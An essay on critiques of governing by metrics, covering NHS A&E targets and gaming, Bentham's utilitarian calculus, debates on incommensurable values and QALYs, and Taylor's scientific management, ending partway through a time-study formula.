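# Critiques of governing by metrics, from utilitarian calculation and scientific management to automated decisions

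## What metrics, targets and automated decisions are

Governments, firms, schools and hospitals judge much of their work by numbers. They count waiting times, exam passes, arrests and sales, publish the totals, set levels that staff must reach, and tie money or jobs to reaching them. Increasingly, they also let software act on the results. People have objected to such practices for two centuries, from the critics of Jeremy Bentham's plan to add up pleasures and pains to those of Frederick Winslow Taylor's timing of factory work. Their objections are more varied than common complaints about "targets" suggest. Telling them apart requires a few definitions, which can all be illustrated with one hospital.

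### The four-hour figure

A metric is a number that people calculate by a fixed procedure and use to describe or judge performance. Probably the best-known metric in the English National Health Service (NHS) is the share of patients whom accident and emergency departments (A&Es) deal with within four hours. The clock stops when the patient goes home, moves to another service or goes up to a ward, not when a doctor first sees them, so the common description of the metric as the share "seen" within four hours is not quite right. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reports in *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) that, on that definition, A&Es in England met the four-hour limit for 74.9% of 28 million attendances in 2025-26.

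The procedure is fixed, but people had to choose its rules. The technical specification from NHS England (2023), the body that runs the service, excludes patients who are dead on arrival and those who return within a week for a planned follow-up. NHS England (2019) had to reissue its rules partly to clarify when the clock stops for a patient who goes to a ward, well over a decade after hospitals became accountable for the figure. The headline figure also combines very different services. Major emergency departments achieved 60.9% in 2025-26, while urgent treatment centres, which handle sprains and minor illness, achieved about 96% or more, so a hospital's overall result depends partly on which of these it runs.

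Putting unlike things on one scale in this way is called commensuration. *What's New with Numbers?*, by the sociologists Mennicken and Espeland (2019), defines it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". In the four-hour figure, for example, a twisted ankle and a stroke each count as one attendance.

A proxy is a metric that stands in for something nobody measures directly. Waiting is unpleasant in itself, so the four-hour A&E figure captures one thing patients care about. But ministers and journalists mostly use it as a proxy for whether sick people get proper care soon enough. The health think tank The King's Fund notes that people also read a poor figure as a sign of strain across the whole health and care system. That strain is much further removed from the waiting times A&E records.

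A target is a value of a metric that someone pushes people or systems to reach, with something at stake. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of English health targets, describes targets as homeostatic control, which is how a thermostat works. A target adds two things to the monitoring that a metric provides: a desired result, stated in advance in measurable form, and consequences that depend on measured performance.

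The official four-hour standard has been 95% since 2010-11, and the NHS last met it over a full year in 2013-14. NHS England (2026) reported that none of 120 hospital trusts with a major department met it in July 2026. The 95% standard now seems no more than an aspiration, and the pressure comes from lower interim targets of 78% by March 2026 and 85% by 2028-29.

Gaming means improving a metric in ways that do not serve the goal behind it, or that harm it. Suppose a patient has waited three hours and fifty minutes, and a nurse moves her to the department's own short-stay ward, which counts as an admission under the 2023 specification. This is good care if she needs a bed and a few hours of observation, but gaming if she is only waiting there for the same doctor as before. The computer record is the same in both cases, which is why gaming is so hard to count. Bevan and Hood also use the word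 for neglecting work that no target covers. It is better to treat that separately, as effort substitution, because staff can do it without intending to deceive anyone.

### Describing, diagnosing, rewarding

People use a number like 74.9% to describe what is happening, to diagnose why, and to reward or punish whoever is responsible, and it is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

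Description is the least demanding use of the metric. The share was 95.7% in 2013-14, fell to 70.8% in 2022-23 and has since recovered a little. Anyone can plot these figures and learn something from them, provided the definition stays the same and hospitals record times honestly.

Diagnosis is harder, because much of the National Audit Office's explanation lies outside A&E. Hospital beds were 92% full on average in 2025-26. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the emergency doctors' professional body, thinks 85% is the level that supports safety and the four-hour target. Patients who came in through A&E stayed 8.1 days on average, up from 7.3 in 2019-20. In April 2026, people who were well enough to leave took up 408,350 bed days. Nobody could work this out from the four-hour figure, and NHS England does not collect the national data it would need to follow patients routinely through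 the rest of the hospital. Until 2020 it asked the reason for every late discharge, but now it asks only when the patient has been in hospital for seven days or more.

Bevan and Hood borrow the phrase "tin openers rather than dials" for indicators like this, meaning that they prompt an inquiry but cannot replace one. In *Performance indicators*, a Royal Statistical Society working party (Bird, Cox and colleagues, 2005) called them "screening devices" and warned against reading too much into them.

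Targets can also be tied to money. In March 2026 hospitals could win a share of £80 million if their major A&E department dealt with 90% of patients within four hours and kept waits of twelve hours or more under 5%. The most improved hospitals could also qualify. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026) reports that all departments together reached 77.1% on the four-hour measure, the best result since summer 2021 and just short of the 78% target. After a similar scheme in March 2025, performance improved for the month and dipped in April. The College is not neutral, since it wants the effort to go into freeing beds. Nor does the dip prove gaming, because it would also be expected if staff had worked flat out for a month and could not keep it up. But the March figure would still mislead a reader who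 took it to show how English A&Es normally run.

Other writers divide the purposes differently. Bird and colleagues distinguish finding out what works, judging the competence of particular people or institutions, and holding ministers to account. In medicine, *The 3 Faces of Performance-Measurement* (Solberg et al., 1997) had already separated measurement for improvement, accountability and research. Behn's 2003 article for public managers, *Why Measure Performance?*, lists eight purposes, including evaluating, budgeting, celebrating and learning, and argues that no single measure suits them all.

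He adds that almost any measure can and will end up being used to evaluate the agency, a point that reformers who copy others seem to forget easily. A hospital that starts collecting a figure to learn from it cannot promise its staff that nobody will later use the figure against them.

### Validity, and how a target can spoil it

Validity is whether a number tracks what people mean by it, whereas accuracy is only whether the number follows its own procedure. Bevan and Hood report a case where even the accuracy was in doubt. In 2004/05 the official share of patients who got through within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, so the gap does not prove that hospitals misreported, but nineteen points is a lot to put down to memory. Even a perfectly accurate figure could be a bad guide to whether patients are safe.

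It makes little sense to call a number valid without saying what it is valid for. *Multiple Measures, Multiple Uses* (2021), a presentation on measures in education, notes that uses ranging from diagnosis to external accountability place different demands on reliability, standardisation and validity. A committee at NICE, England's health guidance body, assesses proposed measures against NICE's *Criteria to appraise the validity of indicators*. These include whether the indicator will lead to meaningful improvement in outcomes, which depends on what happens after people start using it.

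The four-hour figure is supposed to indicate danger to patients. The National Audit Office cites an official analysis in which people who waited twelve hours or more were twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who waited two. It also cites the Royal College's estimate of one extra death for every 72 patients who spend eight to twelve hours in A&E. Both findings concern waits far longer than four hours. The four-hour share is still a reasonable indicator of danger so long as short and long waits get worse together, and broadly they have, because everyone waits when the wards are full.

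If a department has 1,000 patients a week and 750 leave within four hours, a manager rewarded for reaching 78% needs thirty more to leave in time. Getting a patient out within four hours adds a tenth of a percentage point, whether that patient was on course to wait fourteen hours or four hours and five minutes. Saving five minutes is much easier than saving ten hours, so she finds the thirty among patients who would have waited just over four hours. The share rises by three points, but the very long waits, where the evidence of harm is, stay the same, or get worse if she has moved staff away from those patients.

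Every recorded time is correct, and the figure still accurately shows how many people left within four hours. But it has lost its connection with danger, which depended on hospitals having no special reason to work on the patients near the four-hour limit. This is one way to arrive at Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A second target can repair some of the damage, such as the 10% limit NHS England set in 2025 on waits of twelve hours or more, but it also gives managers a second threshold to watch.

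Bevan and Hood point out that when a hospital appears to have met a target, an official outside it cannot tell whether all is well or whether the hospital has neglected what isn't measured, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

### Why institutions want numbers anyway

The most obvious reason to use metrics despite these problems is that they allow comparison. In 2025-26 the four-hour share in major departments ranged from 44% at the worst to 92% at the best. Without a common definition nobody would know that, and patients at the worst departments would have little except anecdotes to support a complaint. Comparisons also need to be between similar services. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* leaves some mental health and community trusts out of four-hour scoring because they see a different mix of cases.

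Numbers also let outsiders hold insiders to account. A member of Parliament cannot judge whether a ward is well run, but she can ask why a figure fell from 95.7% to 74.9%. Mennicken and Espeland trace much of the enthusiasm for quantification to the wish to hold people to account, counteract arbitrary power and make inequality visible. The protection numbers offer against favouritism is easy to undervalue. If the rule is public and the same for everyone, an official who wants to go easy on a friend's hospital has to break it where people can see.

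Collecting monthly figures from the around 200 organisations that provide A&E services also costs far less than sending inspectors to watch each one. But Bird and colleagues wanted the burden of collection weighed against the benefit, and noted that a well-chosen sample can sometimes produce better data than a full count.

These points do not justify every use of metrics. When hospital league tables were about to return in 2024, Bird, who had chaired the working party, opposed them but defended well-designed monitoring in the same article. Bevan and Hood presented evidence of gaming, but they thought the alternatives to targets had problems too.

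### When software acts on the number

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or decides about people, alone or as the main input to an official's decision. The new NHS league tables rank organisations, not patients, but they show how a fixed rule can determine most of the result. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* places each trust in one of four segments, then ranks it within that segment by its average score across the metrics. A trust in financial deficit can rise no higher than the third segment, whatever its other results. Senior managers of persistently failing trusts could lose pay, according to a government announcement carried by the West Bridgford Wire. People still choose the rule and decide on pay, but there is little left to discuss between those two steps.

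Software can also remove people from decisions about individual cases. Suppose a hospital installs a program to order its A&E queue, and its only objective is to get the largest possible share of patients out within four hours. Once a patient has waited longer than that, treating her next adds nothing to the share, so the program will put her behind anyone who can still leave in time. A charge nurse under the same target would feel pressure to do the same, but she can also see an old woman on a trolley and decide to ignore the target. The program can't make that exception unless its designers built in a way to do so.

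Automated systems turn a score into a consequence without anyone reading the score first. They do this in seconds instead of at the end of the month, and for everyone the system covers. If fifty hospitals buy software that contains a bad rule, the rule affects all their patients at once, whereas one nurse following the same rule would affect only her own shift.

### Four different objections

Some critics doubt that a value can be put on a single scale at all, or added to other values. In *NHS league tables*, NHS Providers, which represents trusts, raises a mild version of this objection, asking how the performance of a varied organisation can become one score and one rank and still mean anything. The stronger version, which neither better data nor perfect honesty would answer, is that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale. There may be no fact, for example,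 about how many minutes of waiting equal the value of taking the time to reassure one frightened patient.

Others object to the loss of judgement. An experienced nurse may know that a patient should stay a fifth hour because something about him looks wrong, but the metric still records a breach. People in her position rarely choose the measure, and it seems their bosses rarely do either. *The Good Indicators Guide* (2017), a handbook for senior managers from the NHS Institute for Innovation and Improvement, warns them that they will mostly have little or no choice over the indicators. The dispute is over whose knowledge counts, and it depends on whether the nurse's hunches are in fact better than the rule.

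A third complaint is about how people respond to a number once it matters to them. Sociologists call this reactivity, and Espeland and Stevens (2008), in *A Sociology of Quantification*, include it among five dimensions of quantification. Gaming and effort substitution are both examples. This objection is the easiest to test, since researchers can try to find out how many hospitals game, how badly, and whether patients end up worse off than they would have been with no target. It is also the one that audits and better design might address.

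The last objection is that metrics can change what people want. A doctor may resent the four-hour figure at first, learn to manage it, and after some years go home pleased because the figure was good, without asking how the patients were. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, in which a simplified outside measure comes to dominate a person's or group's own reasoning about value. It can look like gaming from outside, but someone gaming the figure would stop if the reward were removed, while the doctor would go on checking it.

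## Utilitarian calculation and the objection to a single scale of value

The objection that some values do not fit on one scale long predates hospital targets, and philosophers usually direct it at Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English legal reformer who founded modern utilitarianism. Utilitarianism holds that acts and laws are good so far as they increase happiness and reduce suffering. Bentham thought a legislator could in principle find the better law by adding up pleasures and subtracting pains, and he wrote instructions for doing it.

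### Bentham's instructions

Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) explains in one short chapter how to measure pleasure and pain. For one person, the value of a pleasure or pain on its own depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, the legislator must also consider its fecundity (the chance that pleasure will be followed by more pleasure, or pain by more pain) and its purity (the chance that neither will be followed by its opposite). The seventh dimension is extent, the number of people affected.

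The legislator starts with one of the people most directly affected. He adds up the pleasures the act would bring that person, at first and later, and subtracts the pains. He repeats this for everybody else, totals the people who come out ahead, totals those who come out behind, and compares the two totals.

Suppose a town council must decide whether to allow a two-hour concert in a park. Ann would go, but Bill lives next to the park and has to get up early.

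| | Intensity | Hours | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann enjoys the concert | +6 | 2 | 0.9 | +10.8 |
| Ann is in a good mood the next day | +1 | 4 | 0.5 | +2 |
| Ann is tired the next morning | −2 | 3 | 0.5 | −3 |
| Bill cannot sleep | −5 | 2 | 0.9 | −9 |
| Bill is tired at work | −2 | 4 | 0.75 | −6 |

Everything happens within two days, so nearness makes no difference. Bentham's chapter contains no formula for combining the other dimensions, and multiplying them is the simplest way. Ann's net score is 9.8 and Bill's is −15. With 300 people like Ann and 180 like Bill, the gains total 2,940 and the losses 2,700, so the council should allow the concert.

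Hours, probabilities and heads have their own units, but intensity does not. The council has to put Ann's enjoyment and her tiredness on one scale before it can subtract one from the other. It has to put Bill's lost sleep on the same scale before it can compare the totals, although nobody can feel both Ann's enjoyment and Bill's lost sleep. The scale also needs a true zero. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes interval scales such as Celsius, which measure differences but not ratios, from ratio scales such as a yardstick. Unless intensity is on a ratio scale, multiplying it by hours makes no more sense than calling 20°F twice as hot as 10°F.

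Small errors matter. The concert loses by 84 if Bill's lost sleep is rated 6 instead of 5, and by 2,214 if the council sets the zero one point higher, which lowers every intensity in the table by one.

Bentham did not expect legislators to do the full calculation before every decision, only to keep it in view, and he thought their reasoning would be more exact the closer they came to it. He also argued that people already think this way about property. Land is worth more if the owner will have it for longer, with more certainty or sooner. But he admitted that the intensity of the pleasures it might bring, the only one of these dimensions without a unit, "is never thought of", because it depends on what each owner does with the land.

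### Mill on better pleasures

John Stuart Mill, who grew up among Bentham's followers, agreed that happiness is what matters but thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. His argument starts from people who know two pleasures well, such as poetry and push-pin, a children's game. If almost all of them prefer poetry, and would not give it up for any amount of push-pin, then poetry is the higher pleasure. A legislator who simply added up amounts would miss this, since enough push-pin would eventually outweigh any poem. (Bentham never quite wrote the notorious sentence that push-pin is as good as poetry when the quantity of pleasure is equal, and the two men may have disagreed less than people suppose.)

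One pleasure can be worth more than any amount of another and still be measured on the same scale. Suppose the first game of push-pin is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter, and so on. However long the players go on, the total stays below 2, so a poem worth 3 is better than any amount of push-pin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, superiority of this kind is compatible with exact measurement. On Chang's reading, Mill still needs a unit, because he wanted people to maximise happiness much as Bentham wanted them to maximise pleasure.

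It is also doubtful that higher values outweigh lower ones as reliably as Mill's argument requires. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day but works sixteen, and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. Her choice does not mean that she misjudges the value of a life. Mill gives legislators a good reason not to count every extra game at full value, but they can follow his advice and still measure all values on a single scale.

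### A lawyer, a clarinettist and a small pay rise

Incommensurability is a more serious problem for a single scale of value. Chang separates a weak version of the claim, that no single unit measures all values, from a strong one, that no unit measures any two of them together. Neither version rules out comparison. One act can be morally better than another without being better by 2.34 units, as Chang noted in her earlier *Introduction* (1997) to a collection of essays on the subject.

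The best-known argument in this area tries to show more than a missing unit. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Chang later named the reasoning the small-improvement argument, and with a pay rise as the improvement it goes like this:

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse for this person than the musical one.
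2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
3. The legal career with the higher salary is still not better than the musical one.

The two original careers are therefore not equally good either. If they were, the career with the pay rise would be better than the other one. So no numerical scale can rank the careers correctly, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

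Some philosophers reply that one career is in fact better, or that the two are exactly equal, and the person does not know which. That is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how a life will turn out, and more information would then help. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that law is the better career. Broome's own argument depends on a disputed principle about comparatives, but the general idea does not, and it has the advantage of explaining the case by vagueness, which everyone already accepts.

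Chang agrees that one career may be neither better than, worse than nor equal to the other, but she denies that this makes them incomparable. She thinks they can be related in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out her argument with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is so different that it seems wrong to call them equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is plainly worse than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference of a single kind cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. Each step back up the line is a difference of this sort, so Mozart remains comparable with every sculptor in it, including Michelangelo.

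The weak point seems to be the repeated step. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet enough grains make one. The choice between vagueness and parity hardly matters to somebody designing a metric, because on either view a precise score imposes a definite ranking where none exists. It matters more to the person choosing a career, since parity leaves her with a real comparison on which to base her decision.

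### Adding across people

Even if every pleasure had an exact number, it might be wrong to add Ann's to Bill's. The American political philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians neglect the separateness of persons. As Chang explains his view, one person's benefit cannot compensate for another's hardship. Few people dispute that one person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later. Utilitarians apply the same rule to a whole society and accept losses for some people in exchange for larger gains to others. But in a single life, the person who bears the loss also gets the gain. Bill gets nothing for his lost sleep, and no larger person made up of Ann and Bill comes out ahead.

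A utilitarian can answer that the concert makes things better overall, even though Bill is not compensated. Banning it would also harm people, since 300 would lose their evening so that 180 could sleep. If gains to others could never justify a loss to one person, any neighbour who stood to lose could veto a concert, road or hospital. This is a good reply to a flat ban on trade-offs, which Rawls did not propose, but it does not show that simply adding up gains and losses is the right way to make them. A common compromise is to give extra weight to people who are already badly off, but someone then has to decide how much, and Bentham's seven dimensions include no way to do so.

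The English philosopher Bernard Williams, writing in 1973, objected to what acting on such a sum requires of a person. In one of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, could get a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take the job and advance the research faster, so the total is higher if George accepts. Williams argued that people build their lives around commitments like George's. A utilitarian has to treat the commitment as one more satisfaction to add to the total, and must expect George to drop it whenever other people's plans change the result. Anyone who lived like that would no longer be acting on his own convictions, and Williams called this an attack on his integrity.

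George is distressed only because he thinks the work is wrong, so counting his distress as a further harm does not answer the objection. Bentham's caveat about everyday use offers a better reply. People who calculate before every act may well do more harm than people who keep their commitments, so a utilitarian has reason to leave George alone in most cases. But George's commitment then depends on a forecast of its effects, which would not have satisfied Williams. His objection has less force when a health minister uses the calculation, because the minister's personal projects should not decide which patients get treatment. It has more force when the calculation leads to orders for a nurse or a clerk, who may have to do something to a particular person because someone elsewhere worked out that it would produce a higher total.

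### Money as the common scale

Governments have no scale of intensities like the one Bentham's sum requires, so they often use money instead. *Economic evaluation of evidence-based strategies to reduce unhealthy alcohol use* (2025) defines a cost-benefit analysis of a health programme as the savings in other services plus the money value of any improvement in health, divided by the programme's cost. A ratio above 1 means the programme is worth more than it costs. Economists often measure the health improvement in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in perfect health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one.

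Espeland and Stevens see commensuration as something people do to one another, often from a position of power, rather than as the discovery of an existing scale. Somebody chooses the unit, decides what belongs in the table and fills it in. Officials can then deal with far more cases than they could discuss one by one. But anything that can't be expressed in the unit is left out, and people who care about it can look unreasonable for bringing it up. A buyer who knows only the price of Bentham's land, for example, cannot tell that a family has buried its dead there. If the family declares the land beyond price, that is also a political act, because they are refusing to bargain on the buyer's terms.

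Economists often price health by asking people what they would pay for it. *Willingness to pay for a quality-adjusted life year for depressive disorders* (2021) cites a review of 24 studies in which the estimates for one quality-adjusted life year (QALY) ran from €1,000 to €4,800,000, with a median of €24,226. An imaginary programme that costs €1 million, saves €400,000 in other services and produces 30 QALYs would have benefits worth 1.13 times its cost at the median price, 0.43 times at the lowest and 144 times at the highest. No sensible analyst would use the extremes, and some of the spread is reasonable, since a year of health may be worth more to people in some circumstances than in others. But a survey of 17,657 people in nine European countries produced medians of only $1,100 to $2,300, and at those prices the programme's benefits would be worth less than its cost.

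Rawls's objection also applies to this method. Economists usually justify it by the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which many works describe, including *Achieving Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) in Sub-Saharan Africa (SSA)* (2020). Under this criterion, a policy is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Rich people can offer more money for the same relief, so prices based on willingness to pay give their health more weight unless the analyst corrects for this.

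Chang writes that cost-benefit analysis cannot value goods accurately if no unit measures all values. In an earlier essay, however, Chang suggested that analysts might manage without a precise unit so long as they could compare the costs with the benefits at all. Aristotle, who denied that money measures every value, similarly thought an agreed currency might be adequate for practical purposes. But things are always compared in some respect. Two paintings may have clear market prices even if they cannot be compared in beauty. An official can therefore always rank options in money, but money is then a proxy, and he still has to ask whether it reflects the respect that matters.

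### Oregon's list

In 1990 the American state of Oregon ranked treatments from across much of medicine in a single list, so that its public insurance for poor residents could pay for everything above a line set by the budget. The first ranking relied heavily on cost-effectiveness.

A ranking of that kind can look absurd even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose a cream for a rash costs $50 and is worth 0.01 of a QALY, or $5,000 per QALY. An operation costs $60,000 and saves a patient who then lives ten years in good health, which comes to $6,000 per QALY. The cream ranks above the operation because $60,000 spent on treating 1,200 rashes would gain 12 QALYs, while the operation would gain ten.

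Ranking treatments this way shows where the next dollar produces the most health, without implying that a rash is worse than death. If the budget covers both treatments, their order does not matter. But if it covers only the rash treatment, a patient dies so that 1,200 people can stop itching. Rawls would point out that none of the 1,200 stands to lose nearly as much as that patient. An economist might instead blame the data, since 0.01 is a rough guess and at 0.008 the operation would come first. So an odd ranking does not by itself show whether the scale or the measurement is at fault.

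Oregon's commissioners replaced their first list with one that relied more on broad categories of treatment and on their own judgement. This change counts against the formula, but the state still ended up with a ranked list and still had to decide which treatments it would not fund.

### Trade-offs nobody writes down

Defenders of measurement say that every budget involves such choices, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a health authority spends £4 million on a drug that adds 100 years of life in total, and turns down a screening programme that would have added 400 for the same money. It has paid £40,000 for each year of life when it could have paid £10,000. Patients have lost 300 years of life, even if no official ever compared the two options. If the figures are public, voters can at least ask why. *The value of health* (2021) similarly defends cost-benefit analysis as a source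 of clear information that lets decision makers address trade-offs openly.

This argument is hard to answer when the options differ only in amount, as the drug and the screening programme do, but it is weaker as a case for putting everything on one scale. A council that builds a library instead of a swimming pool has given up the pool and should say so. Its choice does not show that the library was worth more, or that the council has a fixed rate for trading books against swimming. If the two were on a par, any exchange rate inferred from the decision would be invented.

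Herlitz (2025), in *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability*, asks what health economists should do if some benefits are incommensurable. He applies the small-improvement argument to health. Suppose that curing some number of headaches is neither better nor worse than saving a life. It is hard to believe that adding one dollar to the headache cures would make them better than saving the life, so the two benefits don't seem exactly equal either. But QALYs are numbers, so an analyst who uses them has to rank one benefit above the other or call them exactly equal.

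The analyst could report several numbers instead of one. In Herlitz's example, technology P adds ten years of life and raises quality of life by 0.2 for eight years, while technology Q adds eight years and raises quality by 0.5 for eight years. Q scores higher in QALYs, by 12 to 11.6. If the analyst reports quality and length of life separately, P scores 1.6 for quality and 10 for length, Q scores 4 and 8, and neither is better on both. The analyst can still rule out some options, such as a version of Q that adds only seven years at the same cost. A health service could also set a minimum for each measure and accept any treatment that meets either minimum.

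But when the scores leave several options open, officials must choose on some other basis, and Herlitz warns that it may be prejudice. He also describes a problem called value leakage. One official chooses between treatments X and Y, and another chooses between Y and X+, which is X for $10 less. Neither version of X is better or worse than Y, so each official may choose either option. If the first picks X and the second picks Y, they get the same two treatments as if they had picked Y and X+, but spend $10 more. Although no single decision was wrong, a thousand such pairs of decisions would waste $10,000.

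Alternatively, the analyst could keep a single scale and accept that parts of it are made up, provided it never contradicts a clear comparison, such as that paraplegia is worse than a headache. This avoids the previous problem, but many different scales meet that condition. If A is better than B, and nobody can rank C against either of them, one acceptable scale puts C above both and another puts it below both. Whether patients get C then depends on which scale the analyst happened to pick. Better surveys can correct an ordinary error in a QALY score, but they cannot correct this, because there is no true ranking of C against A and B.

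Herlitz finds both responses problematic and does not choose between them. For a public health service, the single scale seems less bad, because a public rule, even a partly arbitrary one, gives officials less room to favour one patient over another. Officials who use it should describe it to patients as a rule they have adopted, not as a measurement of whose illness is worse.

### What the weights decide

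The same disputes come up wherever somebody builds a system to maximise a weighted sum. Such a system gives each option a score,

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and picks the option with the highest. Each x is a measured quantity, and each w is a weight that somebody chose. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. If w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1, the system will give up one unit of x₁ whenever it can get more than three of x₂ in return. Anything left out of the formula has a weight of zero. Any two options come out either ranked or exactly equal, so a pair can never be on a par. And if the x's are benefits to different people, the system makes up for one person's loss with another's gain, as in Bentham's sum.

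People can set weights without having thought about any of this. Anyone who ranks hospitals by a plain average of their metrics has given every metric the same weight. Engineers at a social media company who rank posts by the response they expect have to decide how much a comment counts relative to a share, and giving them equal weight is still a decision to treat one comment as worth one share.

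## Scientific management and the measured worker

Frederick Winslow Taylor (1856–1915), an American engineer who had worked his way up from labourer to foreman at a steelworks, thought most of the targets factory managers set for workers were guesses, and wanted to replace them with measurements. His approach became known as scientific management. Brandeis (1911), a lawyer who later sat on the Supreme Court, argued in a brief against higher railway rates that the railroads could save at least a million dollars a day by adopting it.

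### Taylor's method

Workers in the same trade often do the same job in dozens of different ways, which nobody has compared. Taylor (1911), in *The Principles of Scientific Management*, gives five steps for finding the best one:

1. Find ten or fifteen men who are especially good at the job, preferably in different firms and different parts of the country.
2. Study the exact movements each man makes, and the tools he uses.
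3. Time every movement with a stopwatch and pick the quickest way of making each.
4. Cut out the slow, false and useless movements.
5. Join the quickest movements and the best tools into a single series.

Everyone then uses that series until somebody finds a quicker one. It may be one that none of the fifteen men ever performed. If one man takes 4 seconds to grip a part and 9 to fit it, and another takes 7 and 5, the composite series takes 9 seconds in total, three fewer than the faster man. This works if the two movements are independent, but not if the first man grips quickly by holding the part in a way that makes it awkward to fit.

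Managers then turn the method into a daily task. They write down, at least a day ahead, what each man is to do, how he is to do it and how long he may take. If he does the task properly within that time, he earns 30% to 100% on top of his ordinary wage. The planning moves to an office, and eight specialists, including a "speed boss" and a "disciplinarian", replace the foreman.

The method looks best when Taylor applies it to shovelling. Labourers at the Bethlehem Steel Company owned their shovels, so a man might use the same one to lift 30 pounds of iron ore at a time in the morning and less than 4 pounds of fine coal in the afternoon. Taylor's staff varied the load over several weeks and found that a good shoveller moved the most in a day when each load weighed about 21 pounds. The company then provided eight to ten kinds of shovel, including small ones for ore and large ones for ashes.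 This change seems hard to object to, because a man with the right shovel could move more without trying harder.

The same labourers also collected two slips of paper each morning, one with their instructions and the other with their results from the day before. Many could not read, but they all knew that a yellow slip meant they had missed the task, and that men who kept missing it would lose their place in the gang.

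### Schmidt and the pig iron

Taylor's best-known story is about men who carried 92-pound bars of pig iron up a plank into a railway wagon. A gang of about 75 averaged 12.5 long tons (2,240 pounds each) per man per day. Taylor calculated that a first-class man should load 47 or 48. He picked out a labourer he called Schmidt, offered him $1.85 a day instead of $1.15, and had someone with a watch tell him when to lift, walk and sit down. According to Taylor, Schmidt loaded 47.5 tons on the first day and rarely fell short of the task in three years.

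On these figures, Schmidt's output rose to 3.8 times its old level while his pay rose by 61%, so the company's wage cost fell from 9.2 cents a ton to 3.9. But the comparison is not a fair test of the science, because Taylor changed the men, the pay and the rest periods all at once. The old figure of 12.5 tons was the average for a whole gang, and Taylor admits that only one man in eight could physically keep up the new pace. Managers he consulted thought that ordinary incentives might have raised output to between 18 and 25 tons.

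Taylor invited sceptics to check his arithmetic. A man loading 47.5 tons in a ten-hour day carries 1,156 bars. Taylor allows him to be under load for 42% of the day, which is 252 minutes, or 0.218 minutes a bar. Walking 36 feet to the wagon at Taylor's stated speed takes 0.216 minutes, which leaves about a tenth of a second to pick up 92 pounds of iron. Taylor does say that many of the men ran once they reached the plank, which would have saved some time, but the figures fit so closely that it looks as if somebody worked backwards from the answer.

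In *Taylor's Pig Tale* (1974), the management scholars Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni compared Taylor's versions of the pig iron story with the company's records, including a June 1899 report by two of its employees, Gillespie and Wolle, and concluded that Taylor had embellished much of it. The quota seems to have come from hand-picked men who loaded at top speed for a short time. Gillespie and Wolle scaled this up to 75 tons a day and subtracted 40% for rest and delays. Wrege and Hodgetts, also working mainly from primary sources, call the anecdote erroneous in *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations* (2000). A *Letter to the Editor* of a management journal attributes some of the embellishment to an associate of Taylor's who had assembled chapters from his papers and talks.

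This doesn't affect the case for using the right shovel, but it weakens Taylor's claim to have discovered what a proper day's work was, because someone chose the round figure of 40%.

### The stopwatch at Watertown

Workers objected to time study well before historians examined Taylor's account of the pig iron work. In 1911 the US Army was introducing Taylor's system at its arsenal in Watertown, Massachusetts. Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014), a blog that covers labour history, recounts how Taylor sent Dwight Merrick there in May with a stopwatch and warned the officers to prepare the workers first, but they wanted quick results. In August one worker refused to let Merrick time him, the arsenal fired him, and the others walked out. The moulders wrote to the commanding officer that the stopwatch was humiliating and un-American.

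In the same year, Taylor claimed that nobody working under his principles had gone on strike in thirty years. He could say that the officers at Watertown had ignored those principles, and he had warned that hurried changes led to strikes. *A Mental Revolution*, a collection of essays on what became of scientific management, partly supports him by showing that many employers adopted the time studies without the rest of the system, which helped to turn unions against it. But his claim is almost impossible to test if every strike counts as proof that the managers misapplied his principles.

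The House of Representatives' *The Taylor and other systems of shop management* records a special committee's investigative hearings between October 1911 and February 1912, at which Taylor testified at length. The committee did not propose a ban, but from 1915 until 1949 Congress attached conditions to military budgets that stopped the army and navy from spending money on stopwatch studies or on bonuses based on them.

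The most careful criticism from this period came from Robert Hoxie, a Chicago economist who studied 35 workplaces with one adviser from the employers' side and one from the unions. He concluded in *Scientific Management and Labor* (1915) that time study and task setting depended heavily on individual judgement, though managers presented them as objective. The Commission on Industrial Relations (1915), a federal inquiry, lists a staff report by Hoxie among the main sources for its final report, but the book was his own. Later scholars have criticised his research methods.

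The formula that time-study engineers later adopted makes Hoxie's point easy to see:

standard time = observed time × rating × (1 + allowance)

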